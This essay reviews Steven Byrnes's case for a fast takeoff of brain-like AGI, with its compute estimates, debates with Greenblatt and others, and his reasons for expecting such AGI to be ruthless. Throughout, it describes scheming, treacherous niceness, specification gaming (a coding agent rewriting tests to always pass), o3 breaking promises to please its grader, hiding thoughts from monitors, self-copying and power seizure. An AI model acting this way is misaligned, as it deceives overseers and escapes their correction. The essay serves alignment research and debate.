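Byrnes expects so little work mainly because he infers from the brain that intelligence has a simple core. He also argues that brain-like AGI will lack the head start that LLMs got from imitating human text. It will have to reach human understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did in Go, and he thinks a method that can get that far can go further with more training and trivial changes. He notes that children without a grammatical language created Nicaraguan Sign Language for themselves, and says an LLM trained on material without grammar would not start producing grammar.

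Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to name something that would hold the new paradigm back. It would have to leave the system good enough to impress people, yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of any such obstacle. He thinks it would be easy to add neurons, run the system faster, copy it and merge what the copies learn. Researchers stuck on a detail could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood roughly how the brain works.

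A formula from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* shows where Byrnes differs from other people who expect a fast takeoff:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rises steeply, but optimization power rises faster because AIs do the research. Byrnes's argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on this recursive self-improvement, because he expects recalcitrance to be very low once the paradigm changes. If 30 person-years of work remain and the work divides evenly, 15 people can finish it in two years, and 60 people in six months. If three million person-years remain, the same 15 people need 200,000 years, so only an enormous increase in effort could produce a fast takeoff.

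Byrnes agrees that AIs might do some of the research toward the end, but says this would only shorten an already short period. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized this, because by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, its general competence will make it just as good at everything else, and the controversial part of the story will be over.

### Training on ten chips

Byrnes guesses that AGI with human ability and speed will need about one consumer gaming GPU (graphics processor), even for training from scratch. He also puts the computation it will need at a thousandth of what went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the AGI would take about 2 × 10²².

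In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use "ten H100s or whatever". The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them at full speed would complete a run of 2 × 10²² operations in 23 days. Chips in real training runs do useful work only part of the time, and at 40% utilization the run would take about two months. Byrnes estimates "a couple weeks", which at 40% comes to about 5 × 10²¹ operations, a quarter of his other figure. He writes that training on one gaming GPU might take "many months". If such a card performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would need 23 months to do what ten H100s do in two weeks. His figures agree to within a factor of about four, which is close enough for guesses like these.

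Byrnes's figures are still guesses, and he refers readers to an earlier post for the reasoning. A commenter's rough estimate of 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime is 15 times higher than his, and would take ten H100s almost a year, even at full speed. Byrnes also assumes that machines can learn over a hundred times faster than people, through faster chips, parallel experience and fewer human inefficiencies. But a hundredfold speedup would only cut a twenty-year upbringing to ten weeks, and cutting it to two weeks would take a speedup of about 500 times.

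Another commenter objected to counting operations at all, arguing that the brain's strength lies in moving signals across its connections. By that measure, matching a brain would take 5,000 GPUs, though the commenter got this number from OpenAI's o3 model and had not checked it. Errors of this size would make the project too big to run in a basement, but many companies could still do it.

### Greenblatt's case for a slower takeoff

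In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that he thinks the first version of a technology tends to be bad, and that the first useful version of a new paradigm would probably need a huge amount of computing power. He expects somebody with a large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also thinks an idea with a simple core can take a long time to develop, because a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet reaching it took many years of research.

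Byrnes answers, as he also told another commenter, that the weak versions don't count. His 0 to 30 person-years begin only when the new paradigm does impressive things that LLMs can't do. This makes the claim safer than it sounds, because as LLMs improve, the starting point moves closer to superintelligence even if the new algorithm stays the same. But the answer doesn't address cost, since a system could do impressive things that LLMs can't and still need an enormous data centre.

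Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new paradigm with methods that already work. People may not learn by imitation as LLMs do, but he thinks a brain-like system would probably perform better if developers also spent 10²⁶ operations training it to imitate the best data. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and takeoff would be smoother.

Byrnes disagreed. He imagined installing a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said in the same situation. She would understand less, because she could no longer choose to say "huh?" when Bob confused her. Predicting what Bob would say is useful, but Byrnes distinguishes this from imitating him. Greenblatt answered that it doesn't matter which term is used if data from humans makes progress through the human range smoother. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger. Alice's module is a crude way to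 mix the two kinds of learning, and its failure would not show that engineers couldn't find a better one.

The AlphaZero analogy gives Byrnes weaker support than it seems to, because, as Greenblatt pointed out, chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Greenblatt measured progress in standard deviations (SD) of skill among human players, and estimated that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 SD with each tenfold increase in computation. A skilled player is about 2 SD above the median and strongly superhuman play is about 7.5 SD above it, a difference of 5.5 SD. If each tenfold increase adds *g* SD, closing that gap takes 10^(5.5/*g*) times as much computation. Greenblatt's range of about 30 to 300 times corresponds to *g* = 3.7 and *g* = 2.2.

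Multiplying Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² operations by that range gives 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁴, still less than GPT-4 took. At 40% utilization, ten H100s would need roughly 5 to 50 years, but a thousand would need between 17 days and six months. If we accept Byrnes's starting figure, the Go comparison is therefore stronger evidence against building a superintelligence in a basement than against building one quickly. Greenblatt's forecast for AI around the level of top humans is worse for Byrnes, at only 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in computation. If that rate held throughout, the total would be nearly 40,000 times Byrnes's figure, or almost 8 × 10²⁶ operations.

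Byrnes suggested another analogy, in which LLMs are like the older Go programs and the new paradigm is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt noted that this would imply that LLMs would automate a substantial share of human work, and then a new paradigm with vast computing resources would overtake the best people within a year or two. That takeoff would be fast, but very different from a brain in a basement. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect and his whole reply partial, and his later follow-up dealt only with algorithmic progress.

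Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less about timing than their argument suggests. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, which overlaps with Byrnes's range of zero to two years. He put the chance at about 3% that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive AI to ASI in under two weeks, provided that no better-funded group had built powerful AI first. He gave a chance of about 10% that a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress would come before AI could fully automate AI research. He mainly rejects the idea that a small team with few chips would build ASI in an unprepared world.

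### Whether the brain works in parts

Another commenter supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection accumulates small changes that help, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. If there were twenty, researchers might find a few and have a proto-AGI, perhaps one that was incredibly expensive or only as capable as an unskilled person, and then need a long time to find the others. The commenter admitted that a single innovation might supply most of the value.

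Another commenter replied that people who copy the brain need not follow the order in which evolution built it. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually too, but a modern one copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly argued that a design without the essential parts would not be impressive yet, because it couldn't do anything that LLMs can't. He also doubted that researchers could add brain components to LLMs one at a time, because he thinks the components outside the cortex are either irrelevant to LLMs or already familiar to LLM developers. The original commenter still saw no reason to expect the work before proto-AGI to be long and the work after it short, when both might be long.

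Animals make this objection stronger. Rats have a cortex and can't invent rockets, but a machine that could learn its way around a building as well as a rat does would be worth a lot to a robotics company. Byrnes allows that early versions of the new paradigm might make money in robotics, in which case more people would see brain-like AGI coming than his scenario suggests. Progress from there could still be quick. The person who raised the steam engine also suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights, in which case a researcher could go further by changing one number and buying more GPUs.

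### What the history of LLMs suggests

Greenblatt's argument for a slower takeoff depends partly on efficiency improvements taking a long time to find. To understand how methods mature, Byrnes asked him what such improvements had consisted of in LLMs, and later wrote his own answer, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). Christiano thinks, roughly, that people who work on a method soon get close to the best results their data and hardware allow. If so, a new paradigm should mature quickly once someone finds it. But if a method needs thousands of person-years of work to improve its efficiency by orders of magnitude, takeoff should be slower.

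Byrnes thinks that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the Transformer, have added up to less than a tenfold gain in efficiency since 2018, or about 30% a year. Popular estimates of efficiency gains are larger and suggest a long series of improvements. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would multiply efficiency by about 4,000 in eight years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

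Byrnes thinks Epoch's figure mostly reflects its method. Transformers beat the older LSTM networks by a larger factor as models grow, so Epoch's method can show an algorithmic improvement when companies have only made their models bigger. He suspects Amodei of double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but Byrnes would count it as part of the growth in computing power. He was uneasy about correcting Amodei because he has no experience training LLMs.

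Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested part of this directly by training small models with combinations of each year's public model recipe and public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from better models works out to about 24% a year, which is close to Byrnes's figure. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and they argue that model improvements mainly mattered because they made much larger runs possible.

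MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises the study Byrnes relied on most. Most of the innovations tested gave small gains, and most of the total came from a few whose benefits grow with scale. Byrnes likewise expects the next paradigm to bring one large step followed by small ones. But the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers increases with the amount of computation. If the next discovery is like that, a test on ten chips may not reveal how good it is, and a group with a data centre will have the advantage, as Greenblatt expects.

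Anthropic's account of its own progress is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, at most five times as many as GPT-4, yet they are far more capable. Most of that improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs.

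The disagreement is partly about terminology. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho includes better data in software progress and calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Byrnes agrees that data and reinforcement learning have contributed a great deal, but he counts them separately. He expects brain-like AGI not to rely on training data, so he thinks years of data improvements for LLMs are weak evidence about how long brain-like AGI would take to mature.

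Recent data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, are harder for him to dismiss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Byrnes had written that better training data improves this kind of measurement only slightly. If he is right, either OpenAI increased its computation very sharply or its algorithms improved much faster than 30% a year, though extra code in the training data might explain some of the drop. A burst of algorithmic progress eight years into the paradigm would be evidence against the idea that methods mature quickly. Byrnes never thought the comparison with LLMs was strong evidence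 either way, partly because cheap training runs would let researchers on the new paradigm test ideas much faster.

### Regulating something that needs so little

Once the new paradigm is known and developed, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. At the 2025 price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, a training run of 2 × 10²² operations would cost about $13,000. Many people could afford that, so skill would probably be the main limit.

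Governments could find and inspect giant data centres, but Byrnes thinks this would help only marginally. Stopping the research beforehand would mean policing people who play with toy models and publish papers, which he considers too unlikely to be worth discussing. He notes that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. He can imagine only one deliberate slowdown, in which a single group that is far ahead and excellent at keeping secrets spends its lead on careful testing. He thinks this would gain months at best.

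LLMs already raise a milder version of the problem. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Kaplan's figures really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. One proposal, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster able to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the consequences depend on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. He reasoned that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a comparable model would still need 10²⁶ after a threefold gain in efficiency. Byrnes's figure for AGI is 5,000 times lower, so a rule strict enough to cover it would have to apply to anyone who could run ten H100s for two months.

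How much regulation could achieve depends more on how much computation the first dangerous system needs than on the minimum such a system could need. If Greenblatt is right that the first will require a large cluster, governments that monitor large clusters could detect it and perhaps delay it. But they might not have long before such a system needed far less computation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing AI capability will fall about twentyfold in the next year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. If a new paradigm's requirement fell twentyfold a year, it would drop from 10²⁶ operations to Byrnes's 2 × 10²² in less than three years. At twofold a year, the same drop would take about twelve years.

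## Why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to disregard people, and his work on preventing it

Byrnes expects that the superintelligence resulting from a sudden takeoff won't care about people, which makes the takeoff far more alarming. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that brain-like AGI will scheme against people, including its own programmers, and not care whether they live or die, unless someone first invents a way to prevent this. If such a system seems kind, he thinks it will almost certainly be pretending. His argument starts with the source of its motives.

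### How reward becomes motive

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use a new kind of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns a model of the world that predicts the results of actions. An actor proposes actions or plans, and a critic estimates how much reward they would bring. The reward function then scores the actual outcome, and the critic adjusts its estimates. The nearest existing example is MuZero, which looks ahead through possible moves and chooses those that lead to positions it has learned to rate highly.

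In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the critic adjusts its estimates by this rule:

new V(s) = V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated future reward from situation *s*, *r* is the reward that arrives, and *s′* is the next situation. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the critic's estimate for opening a box is 2 units of reward, and the box holds ice cream worth 5 units, with no later reward. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.3. After enough boxes, the estimate will be close to 5, and the agent will plan to find more of them.

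According to Byrnes, everything the agent wants comes from reward in this way. He says that if a programmer set MuZero's reward permanently to zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and never come to care about justice.

He then imagines seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. An observer learns something about Ahmed's goals, and learns that people who queue get ice cream after a few minutes. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if he or she already wants ice cream. Most people would also react to Ahmed himself, perhaps with pity or mild contempt, because they have innate social drives. An agent without those drives could understand Ahmed's feelings well and not care about them, much as a hunter can work out what an animal wants and use that to kill it.

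Indifference alone would not make an AI dangerous, and Byrnes gives the rest of his argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. An AI that can run an innovative company for years needs a way to find the rare actions that work, and he thinks only two ways are good enough. One is imitating people, which he considers the main source of LLMs' ability. The other is consequentialism, wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about. A powerful search covers any available means, so an AI with the innocent-sounding goal of making someone happy might decide to drug them by force.

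A commenter asked how Byrnes knew there were only two approaches. He replied that if another could plausibly reach superintelligence, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This reply is strange because he expects the next paradigm to come from an idea that hardly anyone is paying attention to.

The Ahmed example also assumes that the AI does not directly imitate people. Byrnes says that an LLM acquires human-like desires and habits when it learns to imitate human behaviour. If developers mix imitation into the new paradigm, as Greenblatt expects, the AI might also acquire some kindness.

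### Two ways to get the wrong goals

Without imitation, the AI's desires depend on a reward function that programmers write in code. In specification gaming, an AI scores well under that code without doing what the programmers intended. For example, a program called PlayFun paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. A coding agent that earns points for passing tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Many LLM researchers now treat this worry almost as a joke, because a chatbot asked to help make paperclips helps in the normal way. Byrnes thinks the problem will return once AIs no longer learn what people mean by imitating them.

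Developers could instead train a second model to recognise good behaviour and use its scores as the reward, as they do when training LLMs on feedback. Byrnes thinks this works for LLMs only because the training is gentle. It selects among behaviours the model already has, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained version. When developers train harder on these scores, the LLM finds nonsense that scores well, such as the word "bean" over and over. Brain-like AGI would need strong reinforcement learning to do anything useful, so he expects it to exploit the scoring model's mistakes with competent plans. He also argues that scores based on behaviour cannot separate "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught", and that the AI would learn the second.

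The other failure is goal misgeneralization, in which the AI learns goals that differ from its reward function. An agent chooses plans by the critic's estimates, which can be badly wrong about a plan unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes thinks LLM researchers overestimate this problem for systems that keep learning, because the reward function corrects the critic as soon as the agent acts. He makes an exception for actions that can't be undone, such as an agent editing its reward function or sending a copy of itself elsewhere. His other exception is that an agent may deliberately avoid an experience that would change its goals, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug.

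Byrnes compares the AI's desires to a boat and the reward function to a radio beacon built on jagged rocks. If the programmers steer the boat all the way to the beacon, it wrecks, which represents specification gaming. If they stop steering early, the boat drifts, and they don't know where it is or where the currents will take it.

Continual learning adds to the drift. An AGI that invents new concepts will also think of options that did not exist when its programmers examined it, so good intentions on one day may not last a year. Byrnes doubts that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise it. If the stronger AI has spent six months planning a company, the supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it learned, and that learning might change the supervisor's own goals. His timetable for takeoff would also leave very little time to test any of this.

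### Why LLMs have been nicer

Byrnes agrees with most safety researchers that LLMs, especially those from before RLVR, were probably not hiding murderous plans. He explains this with pie charts that divide a model's behaviour into sincere niceness, niceness that would turn treacherous given the chance, and everything else, including incoherence and bad temper. Pretraining produces far more sincere than treacherous niceness, because kind behaviour in human writing rarely turns out to be a plot. Feedback training removes most of the other behaviour, but it rewards both kinds of niceness alike. If a model started with 60% sincere, 3% treacherous and 37% other behaviour, removing the other behaviour would leave about 95% sincere and 5% treacherous, still a ratio of 20 to 1.

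In June 2025, Byrnes predicted that RLVR would worsen this ratio, because it rewards success by any means. He based this partly on reports from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated more. If each round of training made treacherous behaviour 10% more common relative to sincere behaviour, the two would be equal after about 31 rounds. Byrnes used the term "exchange rate" for the amount the ratio worsens for a given gain in competence. He thought better training tasks would reduce that amount but didn't know whether it could fall to zero.

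The strongest evidence for his prediction comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers wanted or what it believed its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, would reward. The two usually coincide, so they trained two copies of each version on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

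The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The rates for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as double quotation marks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied. Their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

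This is roughly the direction Byrnes predicted, but Højmark and colleagues did not measure treacherous niceness itself. Their test doesn't distinguish a model that pursues only a high score from one that satisfies the grader to protect some other goal. They also left out the safety training that a company would normally add before release.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This suggests that RLVR won't always make a model put more weight on its grader, though one project on another model doesn't refute the o3 result.

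The mathematics of selection helps to explain how both results could be right. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait goes with success. Leaving out a term for changes in the trait itself, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here *z* measures the trait in each output, *w* is how much training multiplies that output's frequency, and w̄ is the average of *w*. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a small simulation in which a trait earned no reward itself. The trait spread when it accompanied actions that did earn reward, declined when it accompanied worse actions, and couldn't change when no action displayed it. So RLVR could spread treachery without anyone rewarding it, provided that some treachery is present and tends to go with success.

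*Physics of RL* (2026) uses another simplified model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about reward is useful in every task. Even if it starts out rare, enough variety can make it dominant. When its initial frequency and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where reward-seeking becomes dominant is nearly a straight line, so making it ten times rarer at the start can be offset by multiplying variety by a roughly fixed factor. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) illustrates how much a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning matters, including through what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics. This leaves more room for optimism about LLMs, since pretraining gives them a good start.

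Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training methods. Measurements like these could let researchers replace Byrnes's pie charts with an exchange rate.

All this research concerns LLM training. It supports Byrnes's general claim that reinforcement learning can undermine good behaviour, but nobody has a brain-like AGI to test. He expects such an AGI to behave worse than LLMs because it would start without any sincere niceness from pretraining. For the same reason, a friendly LLM does little to change his mind. Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, interviewed him again in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) after noticing that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had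 become much more capable while staying friendly and cooperative.

Byrnes has said he would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a model from scratch by RLVR, without pretraining, and it turned out not to be psychopathic. He would "probably" be confused if a model's written reasoning became unrecognisable in any language and the model was still nice.

### Looking for the source of human kindness

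Byrnes works on preventing harm from brain-like AGI. He thinks it is coming whether people want it or not and will probably kill everyone. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (Shapira, 2025), he said he wanted a technical plan for what code to write so that an AGI doesn't try to kill its programmers, its users and everybody else, but that he had no viable plan at the time.

Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and supplies the reward signals. Hunger and pain come from the Steering Subsystem, and Byrnes thinks friendship and the love of justice ultimately do too. On his account, a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish for freedom both come from innate drives, even if the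 striker feels that the first comes from the body and the second from his or her true self. Pride and other social instincts also support the wish for freedom whenever the striker thinks about what kind of person to be.

He supports this with research on rodents, in which small groups of cells in the hypothalamus control aggression, parenting and sociability. He expects the same in people, and guesses that the rules behind human compassion and norm-following would fit in dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. If he could work out those rules, programmers could put something similar into an AGI's reward function. They would have to choose carefully which instincts to copy, because he says human social instincts also include spite and bloodlust.

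A simple rule such as "reward the AI when people smile" would fail in the ways already described. Byrnes is therefore looking for "non-behaviourist" reward functions, which respond to what the agent is thinking as well as to what it does. This is hard because the reward code has to recognise a thought about another person's feelings within a learned world model, which is a vast web of unlabelled concepts. One commenter described his proposed mechanism for human social drives as a kind of learned interpretability, in which the Steering Subsystem learns to read part of the much larger Learning Subsystem. Byrnes continued this work in July 2026 with *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

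Few other people work on this problem. Byrnes estimates that people put perhaps a thousand times more money and effort into making reinforcement learning agents powerful than into making them safe. When a commenter suggested that advanced LLMs could do the safety research, he answered that capable humans could already do it but mostly aren't interested, and he saw no reason why LLMs would change that.

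### Whether brain-like AI could be kind

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that humans pursue goals well enough to build civilizations without being ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and his research depends on this being true. He expects AI to be ruthless if nobody works out how to copy whatever makes people kind. He thinks a solution "probably exists", but allows that a kind mind might need to grow up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which would be impractical for AI.

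Another commenter doubted that people are very kind, and thought incentives explain most of their good behaviour. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine Alice, alone in a snowbound house with her dying daughter, where no one will ever know what she does. He predicted that more than 90% of people in Alice's situation would try to comfort the daughter. That seems right, but a mother's treatment of her daughter is weak evidence of how people treat strangers over whom they have complete power, and a superintelligence with human-like drives would have that power over everyone, with nearly all of them strangers to it.

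A different objection is that developers could select for kindness as evolution did. Faking affection is hard work and people are good at spotting it, so evolution may have favoured real affection. Developers can watch everything an AI does, run experiments on it and perhaps read its internal workings, so they should find it easier to select for kindness. Byrnes replied that a smart enough schemer can copy any behaviour that succeeds, including kindness, so selection would at best be neutral between schemers and AIs that are really kind.

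Suppose an AI gets a reward of 0 for honesty, 10 for a successful deception and −100 for getting caught. If developers catch 20% of deceptions, the average reward for deceiving them is −12. If the AI gets better at hiding and they catch only 5%, the average rises to 4.5. Harsh penalties therefore work only while detection keeps up with the AI. Byrnes expects detection to fall behind, because a smart AI will recognise tests and because penalising the thoughts that a mind-reading tool detects teaches the AI to hide them. He also says that if such a tool did find scheming, training again from scratch would produce the same result. But a reliable tool would be more useful than he allows, because developers would at least know not to release the system.

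A third commenter thought it more than 50% likely that early character training, with more later, would keep LLM-based AGI nice. Byrnes imagined millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. To keep inventing new sciences, they would need to update their weights constantly and have a standard for deciding which ideas to keep. He thinks pursuing that standard would gradually replace whatever niceness they got from pretraining. The commenter suggested continuing character training throughout, so that it always made up a fair share of the updates. This seems a good answer to the worry about dilution, because if a tenth of all updates concern character, that share will still be a tenth after a thousand years. The harder problem is whether anyone could still recognise good character in an AI whose ideas had moved far beyond their own.

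### Where he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

In the 2025 interview, Shapira put Byrnes's estimate of the chance of AI doom at 90%. Byrnes is still more hopeful than Yudkowsky about solving the technical problem. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which shaped people's innate drives. Those drives then shaped what people came to want. Byrnes expects programmers to write the AI's innate drives themselves, so things could go wrong at one stage instead of two, but he admits that nobody knows what to write. A commenter objected that programmers will probably let another learning algorithm produce the reward function, which would bring the second stage back. Byrnes agreed that people might try this but thinks it would fail.

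Byrnes also thinks the target is wider, because an AI wouldn't need a perfect idea of a good future if it were content to hand power to some person or institution, or to let humanity think for a long time and then follow its conclusions. He doubts that "goodness of the future" is a well-defined scale anyway.

This depends on his belief that a superintelligence can care about how it acts as well as about distant results. He originally wrote that Yudkowsky and others seemed to expect that superintelligences would, by default, care only about results. Two commenters told him he had misread Yudkowsky, and he added a caveat.

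One of them also questioned whether such preferences would last. An AI that merely dislikes committing murder might build a successor without that dislike, just as someone who hates touching insects might happily build a robot to pick them up. Another commenter replied that an AI with real integrity would try to pass that integrity on to its successor, especially if its developers asked it to. The first commenter accepted this, but said nobody knows how to create integrity that would survive a large increase in intelligence.

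Byrnes suggested that some preferences about the world might avoid the problem. If an AI wants a certain person to end up with power, it might lock that person somewhere safe, seize power itself and hand it over later. If it instead wants the person to hold power continuously, seizing power even temporarily would defeat that goal, and the AI would have a reason to give its successors the same goal. Byrnes called this a toy example and did not propose it as a plan.
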